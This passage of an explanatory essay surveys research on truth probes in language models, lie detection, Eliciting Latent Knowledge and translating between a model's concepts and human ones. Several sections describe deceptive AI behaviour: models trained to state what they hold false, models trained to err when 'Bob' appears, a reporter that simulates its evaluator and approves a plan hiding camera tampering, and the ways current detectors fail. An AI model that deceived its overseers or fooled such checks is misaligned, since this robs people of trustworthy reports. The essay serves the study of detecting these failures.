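The probe classifies every sentence without "not" correctly and every sentence with "not" incorrectly, because it has learned which names belong together. Training it on all four sentences doesn't help, because the true and false sentences then have the same average, (0, 0.5), and no weighted sum of the two numbers separates them. A linear probe can classify all four correctly only if the network has already combined the two numbers and stored the result.

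Some truth probes have failed on negated sentences. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements that contained no negations. Herrmann and Levinstein report that when they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the accuracy of these probes fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some training on other negated sentences.

The failure depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues measure success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a completely reversed ranking gives 0. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, as in the table above. In the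 middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of statement. The network therefore seems to need several layers to combine "not" with what it has retrieved about the city.

Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models represent truth along two directions, a general one and one that reverses for negated sentences. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7 the reversing direction explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had examined, each explained about 33 per cent. In later layers the general direction dominated, so the two-dimensional arrangement looks like an intermediate stage of a computation.

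### Searching for truth without labels

Training a probe on labelled statements requires people who know the right labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents a method meant to work even when people cannot judge the answers. Instead of labels, the method uses the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the answer to a clear question.

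Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It records the activation for each version and subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations or all the "No" activations, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last. A linear probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average, over all questions, of

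[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss. Without it, a probe could achieve zero loss by outputting 0.5 for every statement. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both probabilities are 0.5, the total is 0.25, and if p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0, it is zero.

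p⁺ = 0 with p⁻ = 1 does too. The method therefore sorts the answers into two groups without determining which group is true. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave more correct answers, although they also describe a way to identify the groups using conjunctions.

Burns and colleagues' method was right 71.2 per cent of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. Asking the models directly, and correcting for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The method's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. In this case, at least, the activations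 still carried the right answers when the output had become less reliable.

### Too many properties behave like truth

Contrast-consistent search assumes that few features other than truth are consistent and confident. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that every yes-or-no property of the questions meets both requirements perfectly.

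Take the faulty atlas that places Riga in Estonia, and let h be 1 if the atlas answers "yes" to a question and 0 if it answers "no". Now consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. For "Is Riga in Estonia?", p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0, so the loss is

[1 − (1 − 0)]² + min(1, 0)² = 0

A correct atlas also gives a loss of zero, as would a rule that answers "yes" whenever the question has an even number of letters. For any rule like these, the first term is zero because p⁺ and p⁻ always add up to 1, and the second is zero because one of them is always 0. Consistency under negation concerns how answers relate to each other, so wrong answers can be consistent too.

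The theorem doesn't show that a linear probe could express all these properties, or that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. In one, the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla read film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative". The researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 per cent. Two standard methods for finding the main groups in data mostly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts. Contrast-consistent search separated them perfectly in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting values.

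In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, an opinion the researchers had chosen at random. The probes detected Alice's opinion and not whether the review was positive. The activations still contained a smaller division between positive and negative reviews, so the network had not lost this information, but the methods found whatever differed most from prompt to prompt.

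Farquhar and colleagues suspect that more sophisticated unsupervised methods will also confuse a model's knowledge with the opinions of a character it is simulating. For example, to write lines for the schoolboy who is hopeless at geography, a model has to represent what he would say, and his answers can be as consistent as the correct ones.

Training a probe on labelled statements rules out the explanations involving Alice and the bananas, but not subtler alternatives. Researchers can only use statements they are sure are true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the true ones also tend to be easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners. A probe might have learned any of these properties instead of truth. Including common misconceptions could help separate truth from popularity, since most people believe them but experts don't. This wouldn't separate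 truth from expert opinion, though, and nobody can supply correct labels for cases where all the experts are wrong.

### Moving a statement from false to true

The best-known evidence for a truth direction comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). Marks and Tegmark studied LLaMA-2 language models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using simple statements that the models were very likely to understand.

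Marks and Tegmark first looked for the activations that affect the model's answer. They gave the model a prompt that listed two statements labeled "TRUE" and "FALSE", followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from a prompt about Toronto. Three groups of activations had a large effect on the answer: those at the city's name, those at the end of the statement (its last word and full stop), and those just before the answer. They trained their probes on the second group because by that point the model has processed the whole statement, and these activations influence its answer.

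In both of the larger models, a probe trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" was right more than 95 per cent of the time on statements about what Spanish words mean. Numbers and Spanish vocabulary have little in common, so whatever the probe detected was fairly general.

The marker also reflected more than the probability of the text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. For negated statements about Spanish words, truth and the text's probability correlated at −0.89. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones in sets of this kind.

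To test whether the model uses the direction, they added it to the activations for false statements and subtracted it for true ones. Let D be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The effect of turning false statements into true ones is

(D for shifted false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the shift raises it from −0.6 to 0.42, the effect is 1.02 / 1.2 = 0.85. The 13-billion-parameter model showed this effect when the difference of averages was computed from statements about cities and tested on statements about Spanish words. Shifting true statements toward false had an effect of 0.97. A direction from ordinary probe training (step 4 above) classified the statements about equally well, but its effects were only 0.33 and 0.52. A probe's accuracy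 is therefore a poor guide to how much the model relies on the direction the probe finds.

However, the direction that separates likely from unlikely text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, even though it separated true statements from false ones poorly. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and probability happened to be correlated in the Spanish statements they used. They also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from common belief using only simple, uncontroversial statements.

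### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging whether such a direction counts as what the model treats as true. An internal state can meet each standard to some degree. Researchers can test a person's beliefs by offering a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. Herrmann and Levinstein note that this doesn't work for a language model, which cannot receive the money and may not care about it. They therefore apply their standards to the model's internal states, which researchers can examine and change.

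| Standard | What it requires | How truth probes do so far |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The right verdict on statements that the model should know | Well on simple facts |
| Coherence | Verdicts that respect logic and survive rephrasing | Fairly well on simple sentences, in later layers |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the verdict that works across subjects | Poorly beyond simple facts |
| Use | The model relies on the verdict to decide what to write | Fairly well in narrow tests |

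Accuracy is a reasonable requirement even though beliefs can be false, because we credit a model with beliefs to explain its success, and a state that was usually wrong would explain little of it. As in Davidson's principle of charity, one starts with easy questions and looks for mistakes afterwards.

#### Statements about which the model has no information

Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest testing probes on statements such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way", which no model could reasonably judge true or false. A probe with only two outputs has to label them one or the other.

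Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, built a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither. They tested it on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Statements in the "neither" class contained invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They also objected to reading only the last token. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" can't be true or false before the word "Latvia", so their training procedure uses every token and identifies which ones carry the signal.

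The usual two-way probes often confidently classified the statements with invented names as true or false, even though the researchers had given them a way to abstain. The three-way probe did better, including on subjects missing from its training data. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that its directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, and concluded that models don't encode truth and falsehood along a single axis.

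Another conclusion is possible. Suppose the first number in an activation records truth and the second records whether the names are familiar. Let true statements have the activation (1, 1), false ones (−1, 1) and those with invented names (0, −1). If there are equally many of each, the average for true statements minus the average for all the others is (1.5, 1). For false statements, the difference is (−1.5, 1). These two directions are far from opposite, even though truth has a single axis of its own.

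Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call a statement true if the model's internal knowledge supports it strongly enough, false if that knowledge supports the negation, and "neither" if it supports neither one. These labels describe what the model's knowledge supports, so they aren't truth values in the usual sense. The statement about the number of people in Riga's central market in 1950 is either true or false, even though a model has no evidence either way. But nothing is called Staakess, so one might hold that the statement about it has no truth value. A probe trained only on invented names could be detecting unfamiliar names, and we can't tell from its success whether it would also recognise an unanswerable question about a familiar city.

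#### Rephrasing, new subjects and harder tasks

Coherence requires more than giving a sentence and its negation opposite verdicts. "Riga is in Latvia and Tallinn is in Estonia" should get the same verdict as "Tallinn is in Estonia and Riga is in Latvia", and "The cup is to the right of the dog" the same as "The dog is to the left of the cup". Poulis and colleagues found that, in the later layers of the model they examined most closely, a probe trained on plain statements about cities also worked on negations and on pairs of statements joined by "and".

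However, adding an instruction can change the direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those for the same statements without the question. Differently worded instructions produced similar directions, so the change came mainly from asking the model to judge the statements rather than merely presenting them.

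A premise placed before a statement can also change the probe's classification itself, as Schouten and colleagues showed in 2025 (recounted by Poulis and colleagues). This is not necessarily a defect, since someone reading a story in which Estonia has annexed Riga also treats "Riga is in Estonia" as true for the time being. But a truth probe may then detect what is true according to the text, and a researcher who wants to know what the model represents as true of the real world has to distinguish the two.

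The probes do worst on uniformity. Poulis and colleagues gave the models statements of increasing difficulty, from single facts to sums with three operations and sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts about cities. But a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, barely better than guessing, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. So the activations did contain information about whether the statements with longer lists were true, but in a form that the probe trained on lists of two couldn't detect.

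The models may also have been bad at the hardest sums, in which case the probes had no reliable judgement to detect. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, and the harder statements were also longer. Their models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and larger models may mark truth more uniformly. When Marks and Tegmark plotted activations for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, true and false statements separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and in the same direction in the largest LLaMA-2. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement. If researchers had a theory of where a network stores each kind of judgement, several directions might work as well as one.

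#### What the model does with the verdict

Marks and Tegmark showed that their direction affects the answer when a prompt asks whether a statement is true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead shifted the activation just before the country's name and compared the change in the probability of the right name with the change for a random one. The direction for "true" from their three-way probe had an effect of 0.44 on their scale, against 0.16 for the difference of averages. The method of Bürger and colleagues scored 0.41 even though its probe generalised poorly, so a direction can influence what a model writes without being a reliable marker of truth.

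Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more demanding test. A model has to advise someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's activation for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was using the marker as a belief. The test is hard to apply widely because how a model uses the marker also depends on its aims, so an honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from an accurate marker but write different things.

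### Models that write what they mark as false

Detecting deception is also the most important practical use for a truth probe, but recent results are discouraging. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested two activation probes, a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's answers, and a judge that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. When prompts gave 31 open models a reason to lie, all four methods worked better on more capable models.

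Cooney then tested 13 models whose training had given them hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. Their chains of thought confirmed the contradiction. The probes and the classifier did much worse on these models. Only the judge still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (guessing would give 0.5). The comparison favours the judge, because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in the chain of thought. The probes may have partly learned to recognise prompts that call for lying. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

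Truth also differs from what a model treats as true, and researchers can separate the two by deliberately giving a model a false belief. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers altered a middle layer of the language model GPT-J so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so it treated the falsehood as true only in some contexts.

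Such a model would be a good test of a truth probe. If the probe detects which statements the model treats as true, it should now mark "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" as true even though the sentence is false, at least in contexts where the model answers as if the tower were in Rome. If the probe marks the sentence as false, it may be detecting something left over from the original training that no longer affects those answers.

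### From single verdicts to a log of thoughts

A truth probe needs somebody to supply the sentence, so it cannot by itself discover what a model was considering. Chalmers proposes a more ambitious programme, propositional interpretability, which would explain AI systems by their propositional attitudes. These include believing, wanting or supposing something that can be true or false. The long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's most important attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, an 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move.

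Chalmers stresses that both the attitude and the proposition matter. A list of active concepts doesn't distinguish a plan to kill humans from a rule against it. A proposition by itself also doesn't show whether the system wants an earthquake or believes that one has happened. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he allows generalised attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. These attitudes can also have map-like contents.

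By this measure, truth probes cover a small part of the task. They detect belief-like states but not goals. Researchers must also train each probe on cases where they know the truth, which are plentiful in a board game but much scarcer elsewhere. Chalmers sees some progress in the propositional probes that list who lives where, but considers them far from open-ended.

Chalmers also accepts that if content depends on a system's surroundings, as externalists hold, interpreting the system may require facts about those surroundings as well as about the network. He suggests that a description such as "the clear liquid around here" would often be a good enough substitute for "water".

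### A verdict is not a truth condition

Suppose a future truth probe meets all four standards perfectly, and we apply it to a model that learned its geography from the faulty atlas. The probe would correctly show that the model marks "Riga is in Estonia" as true, even though the sentence is false. At most, a probe can show which sentences the model marks as true. A sentence's truth conditions depend on its meaning, and checking whether they are met requires a reliable source about the world, such as an accurate map.

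We also can't learn what a sentence means from the probe marking it true. The probe marks both "Riga is in Latvia" and "Tallinn is in Estonia" as true, but the two sentences have different truth conditions. The people who trained the probe had to know those truth conditions, and where the cities were, before they could label the sentences.

A probe's verdicts on many sentences can still be evidence about meaning. A reliable probe would let Davidson's interpreter set aside the schoolboy's answers and work from the sentences the model marks as true. She would then have to compare the verdicts with the facts, and see how they change when the facts and the model's information about them change. But the verdicts could not rule out the interpretation that swaps Riga and Tallinn.

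## What if the model's concepts do not match ours?

Truth probes detect only distinctions that people can put into words, but a model may draw others. Imagine a community whose only word for the weather is "raining", and sort its days into four kinds:

| Day | Is it raining? | Is the air pressure rising? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes |
| D | No | No |

Suppose a community's only basic sentence about the weather is "It is raining," which is true on days A and B. Its negation is true on C and D, and combining the two with "and" or "or" adds only a sentence that is never true and one that is always true. A weather model has an activation that is high on A and C and low on B and D. The activation accurately represents that the pressure is rising, but no sentence about the weather in the community's language is true on exactly those days. Someone who knew only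 this activation also couldn't work out whether it was raining.

English has many words, and people invent new ones when they notice something new. A long description can also replace a word. If an activation depended only on temperature and wind speed, a table of readings could give its truth condition, even if nobody could use the table in conversation. Truth conditions are harder to give when people have neither a word nor a description for what an activation depends on.

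### Alien contents and alien metasemantics

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, use "alien" to describe contents that humans lack. They imagine a community in which people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather patterns, traffic data and much else, and identifies a crucial factor. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a known disease, but it might also cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so that people would hardly know what sort of thing to look for.

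In this example, the factor is at least a property that some things have and others lack, so people might learn to recognise it from examples. That would be harder with an AI that draws maps and keeps redesigning its methods until distance on the page represents a mixture of space, time and politics.

Alien metasemantics concerns how a state gets its content. GPT-3, an early large language model, learned partly from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the way Common Crawl extracts and stores text might help determine what GPT-3 means by "snow is white". They note that whether such a mechanism is alien is independent of whether the content is. An unfamiliar mechanism could produce the ordinary content that snow is white, and a familiar one, such as causal history, could produce content that no human has.

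Cappelen and Dever require a mechanism to suit the job that contents do. If any mechanism would do, someone could claim that the quartz crystals on a pet rock make the rock say that it is snowing. If contents are truth conditions, for example, the mechanism must explain why a state goes with some situations and not others, and the crystals can't explain that. This requirement also limits the Common Crawl example. The archive's storage methods would be the same if snow were green, so they could contribute to the truth condition only together with the text of the stored pages.

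Cappelen and Dever think people could still communicate with a system whose concepts differ from ours, or at least come close. One way is to pair the system's alien content with human content that has a similar function. For example, "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it. Only the report can be true or false, but a listener who treats one as the other will usually understand the speaker well enough.

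People could also adopt the alien content. Suppose they call the mysterious factor "gloobish". If the word means "whatever makes the AI's red light flash", it is easy to introduce, but people learn only about the light from it. If it means the factor itself, and the AI's use only determines which factor that is, people have acquired a new content. If the light malfunctions and flashes at a healthy pigeon, the pigeon is gloobish only in the first sense. Cappelen and Dever prefer the second sense but are unsure how to achieve it, because the way people defer to experts may not work with machines.

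### The diamond in the vault

Even when people have a word for something a model represents, it can be hard to get the model to use the word for that thing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor receives the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, such as closing a door, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

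Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. In one, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond on its pedestal. The predicted footage looks fine, so people would approve the plan. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor presumably had to represent the tampering somehow. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer.

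To see what the reporter might learn, they assume both the predictor and the human reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables and the probabilities that connect them. The human's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

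Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to be a direct translator, which finds the points where the predictor has placed the diamond, checks which of the human's locations contains them, and answers accordingly. But training could produce a human simulator, which takes only the actions and the predicted footage and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
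|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A skilled thief takes it and fakes the picture | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

People can label the cases in the top two rows correctly, and both reporters get those right, so their training loss on them is the same. The reporters differ only in the bottom row, where a person labelling from the footage would write "yes" and so reward the simulator. Any other mistakes in the labels also favour the simulator, since it reproduces them.

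### Attempts to separate the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues consider a series of remedies and look for a way each could fail. For example, the person who planned the tampering could supply the labels, since she knows what happened and may have exploited a weakness in the camera's software that an observer would not think to check. But a reporter could then learn to simulate a more thorough observer, who checks every weakness a human could think of. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

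Developers could also penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that translating a few concepts is simpler than simulating a whole person. But translation gets more complicated as the predictor does, while simulating the person does not. If the predictor represents the world in terms of fields, the translator may have to build up atoms, then molecules, then solid objects before it gets to diamonds. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because the simulator gives the same answer whether the picture is real or faked. However, a reporter could earn this reward by varying its answers at random.

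Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the argument into a theorem. They call an answer y to a question about a variable Y honest if the system considers no other value more probable:

P_A(Y = y given what the system observes) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ given what the system observes), for every possible value y′

Here P_A is the probability according to the system's own model of the world. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, and the training procedure does not favor any of the systems that perform optimally in training over the others. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may then produce a system that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every optimal system simulates the evaluator. They say the results also cover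 systems that only answer questions, such as the proposed Scientist AI.

The theorem doesn't show that simulation is likely when the labels are correct. Real training procedures are more likely to produce some networks than others, though nobody knows whether they favour translation. The impossibility result also concerns only strategies that depend on behaviour alone, whereas developers can examine activations as well as answers.

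Some evidence suggests that examining activations helps. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on the middle layers, usually recovered the correct answer whatever the model's output. But the researchers had designed the errors and knew the right answers, whereas the vault's owner needs help in cases where she doesn't know the right answer.

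*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes that developers tell the model how reliable its evaluator is, vary this reliability during training, and then ask for the answers an ideal evaluator would want. If the model extrapolates correctly, it will report the tampering. But it could instead give the answers that a very attentive person watching the same footage would want, and that person would still see a diamond. To tell which it had done, researchers would need cases where they know the truth and even their best evaluator would be fooled.

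### What would make a translation correct?

In the vault example, if the pedestal is empty, the direct translator should say that the diamond is not on it. The right answer is less clear when the predictor's variables distinguish cases that the human's word doesn't. Suppose a repair system gradually replaces all of the diamond's atoms. One translator might track the object and answer that the diamond is still there, while another might track the original atoms and answer that it is gone. Both read the predictor's state directly and agree on every case that people have labelled. More information about the predictor wouldn't settle which answer is right, because nobody has decided whether "the diamond" still refers to the object once its atoms have been replaced.

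Christiano and colleagues set such borderline cases aside and count only clear mistakes as failures. That is reasonable for detecting theft, but it doesn't help when the predictor has nothing that corresponds to the human's variable. They imagine an AI that predicts what people will say from unfamiliar principles of sociology, without representing what any individual believes. If its reporter were asked whether Anna believes that Riga is in Latvia, it might have no representation of her belief to translate and could only predict what she would say. Friedl and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the developers and the system use the same variables. They acknowledge that without this assumption it may be hard even to define an honest answer.

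The cases people have labelled are not enough to identify the right translation. The human simulator fits them perfectly, and a sufficiently flexible map can make almost any interpretation fit, as the work on alignment maps showed. Christiano and colleagues hope that people could recognise the right translation when they saw it. They compare this to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our whole universe. Finding familiar objects in the code might be hard, but once somebody had found them, the match might be obvious. They admit that they still need to explain how people would recognise the right translation, and in 2021 they couldn't tell whether this was 5 or 50 per cent of the remaining problem.

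### Mapping one ontology onto another

An earlier proposal measures how well a translation preserves predictions. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to states in its model of the world. De Blanc calls such a model an ontology. If the agent adopts a better model with different states, it needs a map from the new states to the old ones to know what its goal now requires.

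In his example, the agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to be at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. For each action x, let T₀ˣ be the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another in the old model, and T₁ˣ the same table in the new one. Let A₀ and A₁ give the probability of each observation in each state. De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to probabilities of old states, and a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, that make these matches as close as possible:

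φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and φ T₁ˣ φ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ

A₀ φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀

For example, φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ translates a state of the new model into the old model's terms, predicts the effect of the action with the old model, and translates the result back. This should agree with the new model's direct prediction.

The best map that his program found in ten runs matched the ends of the old corridor with the ends of the new one, so the goal carried over as one would hope. It matched the new middle place with the old second place with probability 0.503 and with the old third place with probability 0.496. These numbers reflect how useful each old description is for prediction, not doubt about where the agent is, since the agent may know that it is in the middle. When it is there, the old statement "I am at the second place" has no clear truth value.

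De Blanc assumes that both models have finitely many states and share the same actions and observations. He calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies. It also fails where the two reporters differ. Suppose the old model has one state for a real diamond and another for a perfect fake, the two always look the same, and no action turns one into the other. Swapping them in φ and φ⁻¹ leaves all four matches exactly as good as before, so the method cannot determine which state of the new model means that the diamond is real.

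### When two predictors must share a variable

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a translation is guaranteed to exist. They are encouraged that concepts often match in practice. Children learn words from a few examples, which suggests that they have already picked out the likely referents, and neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains them with a latent variable, which neither person observes directly. Call Alice's variable Λ_A and Bob's Λ_B. Wentworth and Lorell assume two things:

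- Alice and Bob agree on the observables. They assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
- Each latent variable mediates between the observables. Once its value is known, X₁ carries no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ given Λ) = P(X₁ given Λ) × P(X₂ given Λ).

Alice wants a guarantee that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, whatever variable Bob has chosen within these limits. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her variable is also redundant, meaning that each observable alone is enough to determine it:

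Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A variable that is both mediating and redundant is a natural latent. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are photographs of the same bicycle, which is either red or blue, and each photograph also has a random speck of dust on the left or the right. The bicycle's colour is a natural latent because we can learn it from either photograph, and once we know it, seeing one photograph doesn't help us predict the other. Now suppose Alice's variable is the colour, and Bob's is the colour together with the position of the speck in X₁. Bob's variable also mediates, and Alice can compute hers from it, but Bob can't compute his from hers because the colour doesn't determine where the speck is. If both of them use natural latents, each can compute the other's, so the two variables carry the same information.

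Whatever explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ must contain anything that they both reveal, so Bob's variable must contain Alice's. Bob could also use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, since each trivially mediates between the two. Alice's variable is a function of both only if it is redundant.

The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

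Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires a feature that can be determined from either observable alone and that accounts for all the dependence between them. The theorem also guarantees only that a function from Bob's variable to Alice's exists. The function might be too complicated to find, and Wentworth and Lorell note that people would still have to work out which words go with which latents.

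The assumption that Alice and Bob agree is also awkward, because people want powerful predictors precisely for the cases where their judgments are better than ours. But Alice and Bob need to agree only about X₁ and X₂, and may disagree about everything else.

In the vault example, let X₁ and X₂ be the pictures from two cameras, and let Alice's variable be whether the diamond is really there. If a thief can fake both pictures, neither determines her variable, so it isn't redundant. Approximation makes this worse. If one in a thousand pictures of a diamond is fake, such a picture leaves only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there. Bob's variable could then be "the pictures show a diamond", which is close enough to Alice's for the approximate theorem but wrong whenever someone has tampered with the cameras.

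Different observables might help, since real thefts leave traces in many places. A scale under the pedestal and a stolen-jewel dealer's stock could each reveal whether the diamond is gone. A variable that explains both is more likely to represent the diamond than its picture. But someone must still choose the observables, and a skilled enough thief could tamper with the scale too.

### What a model can put into words

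A model trained on human text may share many of our concepts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for internal representations that a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how strongly a representation affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers use the name "J-space" for the representations that the lens picks out.

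Gurnee and colleagues found that the model could report what was in this space, hold it there on request and use it for the intermediate steps of silent reasoning. For example, Anthropic, which makes Claude, explains in its summary of the work that once "France" is active in Claude's J-space, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the space, it still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its "higher-order cognitive functions".

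This narrows the problem of alien concepts somewhat. If a model needs these representations for harder reasoning, then its reasoning about a complicated plan to steal a diamond might pass through states that correspond to human words. An investigator could look for "camera" or "fake" among those states without waiting for the model to write the words.

But the J-space is small, and most of what the model does, including recalling simple facts, does not involve it. The lens selects representations by their effect on words, so finding familiar words in the J-space is no evidence about what the rest of the network represents. If the model has a concept that we lack, it could use that concept outside the J-space, or the concept could appear there only as the nearest English word.

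The word associated with a state also doesn't determine the state's truth condition. A state that makes the model ready to write "diamond" might represent that a diamond is on the pedestal, that the camera shows one, or that the owner believes one is there. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to remove the diamond while leaving the picture and the owner's belief unchanged, and see whether the state changes.

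## How can the truth value of an output be checked from outside the model?

If the vault's owner can open the vault and look, she doesn't need to know what the predictor's activations represent. Similarly, anyone who reads English can compare a model's sentence with the world without examining the network or any internal marker of truth it may have. But chatbots write far more long answers than people have time to check, so researchers have tried to automate the comparison.

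### From a paragraph to a score

Suppose a model writes this:

"Riga is the capital of Latvia. According to legend, it will sink if it is ever finished. Its central market opened in 1930, in halls made from old airship hangars. It is bigger than Tallinn, but it has been shrinking since 1990."

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A language model first splits each sentence into claims, each of which has to make sense by itself, with its pronouns replaced by names. A second program receives each claim with retrieved evidence and labels it "supported" or "not supported". The labels are then combined into a verdict on the whole answer. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FActScore (2023) was the first proposal to check long texts claim by claim. SAFE (2024) works similarly.

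The result applies to the paragraph only if each claim keeps the truth condition it had there, and any step can accidentally change that condition.

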